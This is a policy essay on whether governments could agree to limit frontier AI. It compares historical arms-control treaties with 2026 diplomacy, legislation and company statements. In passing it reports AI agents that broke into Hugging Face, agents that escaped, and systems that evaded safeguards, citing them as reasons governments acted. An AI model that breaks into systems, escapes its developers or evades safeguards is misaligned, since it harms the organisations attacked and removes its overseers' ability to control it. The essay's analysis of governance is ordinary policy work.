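Governments have negotiated over dangerous technologies before, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Guerreschi lists Yoshua Bengio, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who have pointed to the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a model. That plan failed within months. Later campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons produced treaties, but the countries with the largest stocks of each weapon refused to join. The great powers joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Soviet Union then secretly violated it for almost two decades.

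### The Baruch Plan

At the end of 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many of the scientists who had built them expected an arms race. The State Department asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to design a system of international control. They concluded that inspections would not be enough. Under their plan, a UN authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, so a plant in anyone else's hands would be an obvious violation. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a decisive head start if the arrangement collapsed.

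President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan to the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) recounts that Baruch changed it first, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. His speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto that punishment. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan. It would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months, but it left each state to punish its own violators and kept the veto.

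The American and Soviet plans each asked the other side to take the first risk. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was fully working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

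Inspection was an even harder problem. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where American bombers should strike. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

The dispute over the veto got more public attention than it deserved. Critics such as the under secretary of state, Dean Acheson, pointed out that if a great power started building bombs in defiance of the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told Americans that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise. MIRI's draft AI treaty is closer to the critics' view, since its vetoes do not stop a party from using force.

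On 31 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs that year and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, but he told an American journalist in October 1946 that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a Soviet proposal for inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification. Gromyko later said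 he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. This precedent weakens the case for treating Xi Jinping's calls for global AI governance as a sign that China would sign a treaty.

Many American officials weren't eager for a deal either, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

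Zaidi and Dafoe nonetheless find some encouragement in the episode. Within a year of Hiroshima, a plan that would normally have seemed naive had become the official policy of the only country with the bomb, though some of its supporters were cynical and much of the support soon faded. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* adds that bitter rivals later cooperated on arms control in the SALT agreements. The first came in 1972, when both countries had large arsenals and could count each other's missile launchers by satellite, so neither had to give up a monopoly or admit inspectors.

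### Landmines

The campaign against antipersonnel landmines bypassed the great powers. The International Committee of the Red Cross raised legal objections to mines in the 1970s, but governments agreed only to minor restrictions, and as late as 1994 every government still considered mines legal. Several organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and by 1999 it had more than 1,400 member groups in some 90 countries.

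*The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000) credits these groups with turning landmines from a military question into a humanitarian one. They told the stories of people maimed by mines, publicised shocking estimates of how many mines lay in the ground, and recruited famous supporters. They also argued to governments that mines had limited military use. It helped that diplomats had few other arms control talks to occupy them at the time.

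Belgium banned mines in March 1995. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a treaty by the end of the following year. They negotiated outside the usual UN forum, where any state could block a decision. More than 120 states signed in December 1997, and the treaty entered into force fifteen months later, faster than any major agreement before it. Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* records that Williams, the campaign's coordinator, took this as evidence that small and middle powers can work with civil society.

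The 35 states that have not joined the mine ban treaty include the United States, China, Russia and India, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, argues that the treaty changed the behaviour of even some of these states. The most important example is the United States, which in 2014 renounced using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. But later administrations reversed that policy, restored it, and then sent mines to Ukraine, so the norm has constrained the United States only weakly.

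Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested members' commitment to the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all withdrawn, which Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine is still legally bound by the treaty but makes and uses mines. All five states that left border Russia, as does Norway, which has stayed in the treaty.

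The landmine ban treaty still covers most of the world, with 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Researchers recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025. Campaigners in the 1990s cited a figure of more than 24,000 deaths a year from mines, but that was an estimate rather than a count, so comparing the two figures can't show how many lives the ban has saved.

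### The nuclear weapons ban

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in 2007, modeled itself on the landmine campaign. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Supporters then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which can open negotiations by majority vote. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans having or using nuclear weapons. It has been in force since January 2021.

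The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons now has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Growth has slowed, with only two states joining since early 2025, when the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* counted 73 parties. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026.

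Countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons have mostly stayed out of the treaty as well. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) reports that 33 of 45 states in Asia support the treaty, and that the opponents include Japan and South Korea, which the United States protects. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the text.

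Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026), who both work for ICAN, argue in *One Year In* that the treaty strengthens the norm against nuclear weapons and builds a framework for eliminating them. ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, credits the recent conference with influencing two nuclear powers: Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France widened compensation for people harmed by its tests. These steps help victims of past explosions but don't remove any weapons. The treaty's parties expressed alarm that nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. Opponents say the ban could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

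The campaigns to ban landmines and nuclear weapons used much the same methods, so the weapons themselves probably explain most of the difference in their results. A government that gives up landmines usually loses only a convenience, whereas a nuclear-armed government believes its weapons keep it from being attacked.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments led the effort to ban biological weapons. Britain proposed a separate ban in 1968, after talks covering both biological and chemical weapons had made little progress. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme. His advisers thought that germ weapons were unreliable, that the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries. Scientists had some influence, notably the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who pressed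 the case with Henry Kissinger. The Soviet Union accepted a separate ban in 1971, and states signed the treaty in 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. American officials could accept the lack of inspections and the veto because they placed little value on the weapons they were giving up.

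Soviet leaders valued biological weapons more. Around the time they ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, they created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a huge weapons programme and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

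Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a similar programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. When neither side in an assurance game can inspect the other, each may cheat because it thinks the other is cheating. Earlier visits to American sites might have removed one motive for the Soviet programme, though they would not have persuaded officials who wanted the weapons anyway.

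Governments tried from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work. The convention now has more than 185 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, but still has no inspectors.

### What separated the cases

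The table compares the four cases. The last column shows the time from the start of the campaign, or of formal negotiations, to the signing or adoption of a text.

| Case | Did the main powers join? | Could others see a breach? | How much did the owners value it? | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No agreement | Only with intrusive inspection | Very highly | Failed after six months |
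| Landmine ban | No | Often, once someone had laid mines | Little, until a threat appeared | 5 years |
| Nuclear weapons ban | No | Tests and missiles, yes; hidden warheads, hardly | Very highly | 10 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Rarely | Little in Washington, highly in Moscow | 4 years |

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but how much states value what is banned seems to matter most. States quickly gave up weapons they thought they could do without, though the landmine withdrawals show that they can change their minds when they feel threatened. Rutherford also expects such campaigns to work mainly against weapons of doubtful military use. The speed of negotiations is a poor guide to a treaty's success, because the Biological Weapons Convention took the least time to agree and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

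Treaty violations are easier to respond to when they are visible. Visibility did not stop Ukraine from using mines, but it did let other governments and campaigners object within months. Soviet cheating on biological weapons went unproven for so long that nobody could respond to it.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

Private ownership sets AI apart from all four weapons. In 1946 a UN authority would have had hardly any civilian nuclear industry to take over, whereas AI was already valuable and used worldwide when Zaidi and Dafoe compared the two in 2021. An AI authority with the powers Oppenheimer's group wanted would have to take over some of the world's most valuable companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) says there is no political appetite for even an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

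The biological convention is the closest of the four to AI on this point, since drug companies use much of the same equipment as weapons makers. The US government gave commercial secrecy as one reason for refusing inspections, and AI companies would have at least as many secrets to protect. Still, the agreement to protect the ozone layer restricted a profitable class of chemicals, so commercial value doesn't rule out a treaty. Private ownership could even make a treaty easier to accept in one respect, because a government can restrict a company without giving up a weapon of its own. That advantage shrinks as armies come to depend on the same companies' models.

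The comparison with nuclear arms control also fails because there may be no level of AI capability that a country would consider enough. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind in AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits in 1972 because each already had enough warheads to deter the other. A government that expects every improvement in AI to bring a further advantage has no obvious point at which to stop. It might still stop if it thought the next improvement could destroy it, as treaty campaigners are trying to show.

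Campaigners for an AI treaty lack the kind of evidence that earlier campaigners had. Politicians in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs. Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape human control. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 gave campaigners an incident to point to, but politicians still have to infer the greater danger from it.

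AI has some advantages over the earlier cases. Nobody owns a superintelligence yet, so no government would have to give one up. States have also banned at least one weapon before it was widely used, blinding lasers in 1995, though armies had little need of them. Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on AI, whereas the United States had one on nuclear weapons in 1946. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A gap that small allows a more equal bargain, but a cap that froze it could still look unfair to Beijing. The Soviets rejected Baruch's plan partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, according to research by Boudreaux that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews.

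Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, found that successful campaigns need uncertainty among policymakers, a chance to present the issue in a new way, substantial resources and strategic partners. Policymakers are very uncertain about AI, and the Future of Life Institute's endowment helps provide resources. Campaigners are also trying to present a technology race as a shared loss of control. They most need a partner like Canada, willing to call the negotiations itself and set a date for signing.

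### A treaty without the United States and China

If such a partner came forward but neither the United States nor China did, Bower's work would give the best reason to go ahead anyway. A treaty can change what people consider acceptable, and states outside it may adjust their conduct without signing. Members could also pass domestic laws and refuse to host forbidden projects, and investors and engineers elsewhere might come to see such work as disreputable. After a serious accident, the United States and China would have a treaty text ready to join.

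This argument is reasonable for many uses of AI, because each country that complies prevents some harm whatever the others do. The landmine ban worked this way, since people in a country without mines are safer even if Russia keeps millions of them. But superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, including in countries that had banned it.

How much a treaty reduces risk depends on who signs it. In a hypothetical case where ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence over the next decade, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If nine of the ten are American or Chinese, a treaty that stops only the tenth lowers the risk to about 37%, while one that stops the other nine lowers it to 5%. A norm that made the nine somewhat more careful would also help, but the nuclear ban gives little reason to expect much restraint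 from governments that think their security depends on the technology.

A coalition of states without the United States could try to do more than set a norm, because some of them, notably the Netherlands and South Korea, control supplies that AI developers need. The landmine campaign had no such leverage. But these countries also depend on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands and Japan joined the landmine treaty even though the United States did not, while South Korea stayed out. None of the three has joined the nuclear ban. If the United States treated AI as essential to its military strength, they would have to risk their alliances with it to cut off those supplies.

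## How far have governments moved?

No state has accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI. But in 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about the risks, and more than twenty leaders asked for international oversight. The table grades the main steps up to early December. It labels commitments without legal force "political" if governments made them and "voluntary" if companies did.

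| Step | Date in 2026 | Grade | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September | Political | Exchange views and communicate about AI incidents |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | Political | Common standards; explore an international institution |
| White House accord with six companies | September | Voluntary | Safety measures without formal enforcement |
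| Bills to ban superintelligence | September | Binding national law if passed | National bans and a duty to seek international ones |
| Paris Call for AI Security | 9 November | Political for states, voluntary for companies | Independent evaluations, incident reports, ways to interrupt models |
| US rules on remote access to chips | 16 November | Binding national law | Further restrict China's access to computing power |
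| US–China understanding on military AI | 19 November | Political, and unwritten | Keep humans involved in military decisions |
| Bridgetown call | November | Political | Begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks |
| "Manchester Compact" | Proposed for November 2027 | Probably political | Four principles for keeping AI under control |

The only binding step already taken is an American rule aimed at China, the country whose cooperation a treaty would need most.

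### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump visited Beijing in May, received Xi in Washington in September and met him again in Shenzhen in November. According to To Vima (2026), the White House presented the first meeting as a businesslike trade reset, while Beijing presented it as the start of a multiyear framework for "strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also uses that phrase.

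AI played a modest part in the Xi-Trump meeting in Beijing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

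The Washington summit produced more definite results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Despite the name, SI here means AI in general. Trump wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese account of their next meeting still used the old one.

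Both governments announced the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Because both did so, the channel is the best documented result of the three meetings. It also resembles one of the early steps that MIRI's researchers expect on the way to a treaty. But the White House's sentence about it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

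The accounts of Shenzhen are harder to reconcile. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026) that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In the official Xinhua news agency's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. This account gives Xi's position without describing an agreement, and it doesn't mention the military. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding Bessent described.

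Bessent's wording also varied during the interview. He first applied the rule to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a "major military operation". If a person had ordered the operation, a drone that chose its own targets would break the first version of the rule but not the last. The US military has a practical interest in the looser version, having announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

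Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put it in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but so far it rests on American officials' accounts of a conversation.

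Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the guardrails in writing there, but they will also have to spend time on trade. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the meeting is likely to take up the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce. The truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

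### Chip controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced AI chip China can buy under licence. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply.

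Chip controls could help a treaty because, in Gan's model, a country with less computing power takes longer to catch up by cheating, which gives the other country more time to notice. But the controls also encourage China to replace foreign chip factories with its own. Inspectors would rely on the foreign factories to track chips, so a treaty would then depend on access to the Chinese ones.

They also make it harder to convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants a mutual limit. Bessent told CNBC that the United States is ahead and "must stay ahead". If the United States offered a cap on computing alongside tighter chip controls, Chinese leaders could reasonably distrust the offer, as Soviet leaders distrusted the Baruch Plan.

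### The leaders' call at the United Nations

The widest statement of concern came from other governments. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway launched a call, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Aguirre's count of 22 countries is slightly too high.

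The signatories asked three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

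The leaders did not ask for a binding agreement, although The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the safety measures they called for as binding. They used the word "mandatory" only for testing within protocols that the companies would develop. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that they also did not ask for a slowdown. The institution could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders did not propose letting it stop the model's developer.

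PYMNTS reported that more than 30 political leaders want an international AI agency. The report probably refers to this call, since it stayed open for further endorsements. If so, the leaders agreed only to explore creating an agency. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the call was launched. The signatories include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which gives the group some leverage over chips.

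During the same week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

### Paris and Bridgetown

Emmanuel Macron brought in some of the missing governments with the Paris Call for AI Security, announced on 9 November. Developers promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell’AI* (2026). Evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as harmful use, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI were among the seven companies taking part. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

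Britain and Japan joined the discussion, though Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might monitor models in different ways. That could allow the inconsistent national rules a treaty is supposed to prevent.

Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by the time of a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, later that month. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he wants companies to accept the call's principles as a condition of access to markets. That would attach consequences to a voluntary promise, as LaForge and Orr recommend, but it would take legislation or trade rules that the signatories have not yet adopted.

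The summit ended with a modest request from Guterres that UN members begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to get the talks going.

### Britain's plans for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has gone further than most leaders in describing the danger. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a tipping point because recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, and Burnham wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

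10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails that Burnham proposes. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine, and criminals should be kept from using it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit.

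These principles fall well short of addressing the danger described. If the danger is that AI will soon improve itself without human direction, the obvious measure is a limit on that kind of research, but the guardrails do not include one. An outside expert could report that a developer had automated its research but would have no power to stop it. The compact is also not due for almost a year, although Burnham's announcement warns that the tipping point is close.

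The value of a compact would depend on American participation. The US counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

### The White House accord

At home, the Trump administration has preferred promises from companies. Its September accord with Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies has no formal enforcement mechanism. All six companies are American, so the accord cannot reassure a developer that fears being overtaken by a Chinese rival.

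A month later, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for shared containment standards, independent oversight and a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted developers, as a first step, to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks. They argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough to secure any of this.

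### The American and British bills

Legislators have proposed far stronger measures than their governments have. Alex Sobel presented a British bill on 8 September. Bernie Sanders introduced an American one in the Senate on 23 September, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day. The table compares the two bills' terms, taken mainly from Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

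| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| What is banned | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or subverting human authorities |
| What else is restricted | Advanced AI, trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new department has set safety rules | "Precursors" that could materially contribute to superintelligence |
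| International aim | Agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent it anywhere | British leadership of a coalition for a global ban |
| Stage | In committee in both chambers | Second reading scheduled for 13 November |

The sponsors of the American bill narrowed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this already described the leading models of 2026. The introduced version covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. That is much closer to what campaigners mean by superintelligence, though a court would still have to decide which humans to compare the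 AI with.

The pause would take effect well before any dispute about that definition. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. With the threshold at 10^25 operations, this would stop nearly all frontier work in the United States. Read literally, the pause could also stop a developer from retraining an existing model to fix a safety fault, unless the text makes an exception. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could force a company to dissolve.

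The duty to seek international agreements is much weaker than the domestic pause, because Congress can order American companies to stop, but China would have to agree to negotiate. The United States might therefore slow down alone for as long as the talks took. MIRI's researchers estimate that slowing down alone would gain only about six months, so this risk is the best argument against the bill for someone who shares its purpose.

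The British definition has a different weakness in that it doesn't require a system to be more capable than people in general. It depends on what the system can do to the state, which suits a national security law. Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI tools to disrupt Britain's welfare department in November. If a model could carry out such an attack by itself, a lawyer might argue that it met the definition, provided the damage to national security was serious enough. The power to restrict precursors would be more useful, since it would let the government act before anyone had built the prohibited system.

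Neither bill is likely to pass. Cappelletti thought the American one had little chance in a Republican Congress, even with endorsements from current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes, but the present bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Trump could then veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A wider coalition may be possible, because Sanders and Steve Bannon already both oppose data centres, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes.

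Stan reports that the British government called Sobel's ban the wrong approach, and the bill has almost no chance without the government's support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers have also rejected a much smaller demand, a "kill switch" for emergencies. Lord Clement-Jones had proposed it in the House of Lords as a last resort to protect critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. A similar American proposal may have better prospects. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their own AI systems, and Mynet reports that both Republicans and Democrats sponsored it in July.

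### Official reasons for refusing a treaty

The Trump administration objects on several grounds, starting with sovereignty. According to VOA, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He has also called AI "almost completely good" and refuses any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At home, his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models but includes measures against national security risks.

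Competition with China probably matters most. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a view many campaigners reject.

Bessent argues that AI-based attacks come from foreign models, mostly Chinese ones, and that the best defence is for American developers to stay at the frontier. This is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a mutual limit, which would also restrict future Chinese models, though not the ones attackers already have. But the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own agents, which doesn't fit Bessent's premise that the attacks come from foreign models.

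Other governments give different reasons. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the bloc's AI Act sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue systems. The Act is binding, but it applies to the European market, so it cannot stop a company elsewhere from training a model it never sells in Europe. China says it supports global governance of AI, yet its foreign ministry answered an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with a warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Beijing seems to object more to rules that American companies design with American leadership in mind than to international rules in general.

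Trump dismissed guardrails altogether in September, but by November he was announcing joint ones with China. He has not said what they are. This softening matters because the campaigners' plans depend heavily on the leaders of the US and China.

### The deadline for red lines

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set for the end of 2026. The understanding about military AI comes closest to a red line, since it names something that AI must not do. But it covers only two countries, is unwritten, and includes no means of verification, while the *Global Call* calls for clear and verifiable limits with robust enforcement.

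The UN's timetable also runs past the deadline. In November its members were still being asked to begin discussions, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted safeguards within the following twelve months. Ministers and UN officials had separately called for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons to open in November, but even if those began on time, they could not produce a treaty by the end of December.

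### What moved governments?

Campaigners' influence is easiest to see in the bills. ControlAI drafted the British bill with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and published it before any MP had introduced it, as the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. ControlAI also advised on the American bill.

Politicians mostly cite reasons other than campaigning when they explain their positions. The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had evaded safeguards and warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Sanders's office cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and complained that companies had promised to pause if their technology became dangerous but had taken no meaningful steps to back this up, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Burnham referred to briefings from the AI Security Institute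 and talks with the heads of AI companies. However, politicians rarely credit lobbyists in public, so campaigners may have had more influence than these explanations suggest.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can't have prompted either bill by calling for a slowdown, because they did so some days after Sanders announced his bill on 3 September and Sobel presented his on the 8th. The incidents that became public in July could have prompted the bills, but Sanders was already looking for ways to slow AI in March, when he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* supports that bill with the pause letter of 2023 and earlier remarks by Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about slowing down if others did. Members of Congress were therefore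 using both company statements and a campaign document before the public knew that any agents had escaped.

On 23 September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Governments have endorsed much the same list in the Finnish and Norwegian call, the Paris Call and Burnham's guardrails. None of these includes a pause or a ban, the demands that set the campaigns apart. This suggests that campaigners have so far had more success in raising alarm than in getting governments to adopt their remedy. The overlap with the companies' requests doesn't prove that the companies wrote the agenda, because testing and incident reporting are normal first steps in regulating any dangerous industry.

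The British plans for the G20 are harder to explain. In September, more than 70 parliamentarians asked Burnham to use the presidency to seek an agreement, and by 9 November he was proposing to put AI at the forefront of the presidency. The campaign may have persuaded him, or he may have acted because his own experts were alarmed and he needed an agenda for the presidency. Only Downing Street's internal papers could show which mattered more, and governments usually keep such papers closed for decades.

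## What have AI developers said about slowing down by agreement?

Governments have so far endorsed the testing and incident reports that AI companies asked for, but not the slower pace that several heads of those companies also say they want. It is hard to judge from headlines how much they want it, because supporting a slowdown can mean very different things. An executive may only think that slower would be better, may offer to slow down if competitors do, or may ask a government to act. The strongest statement is a commitment to slow down whatever anyone else does. Unlike an opinion, a commitment requires action, and others can see if the company breaks it.

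### From 2023 to Davos

Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every developer to pause for six months. He asked Congress for an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety rules. He also wanted the United States to lead on international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He did not support the pause. He told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but that he thought audits and safety tests mattered more than a fixed delay and was not sure what anyone would do when the six months ended.

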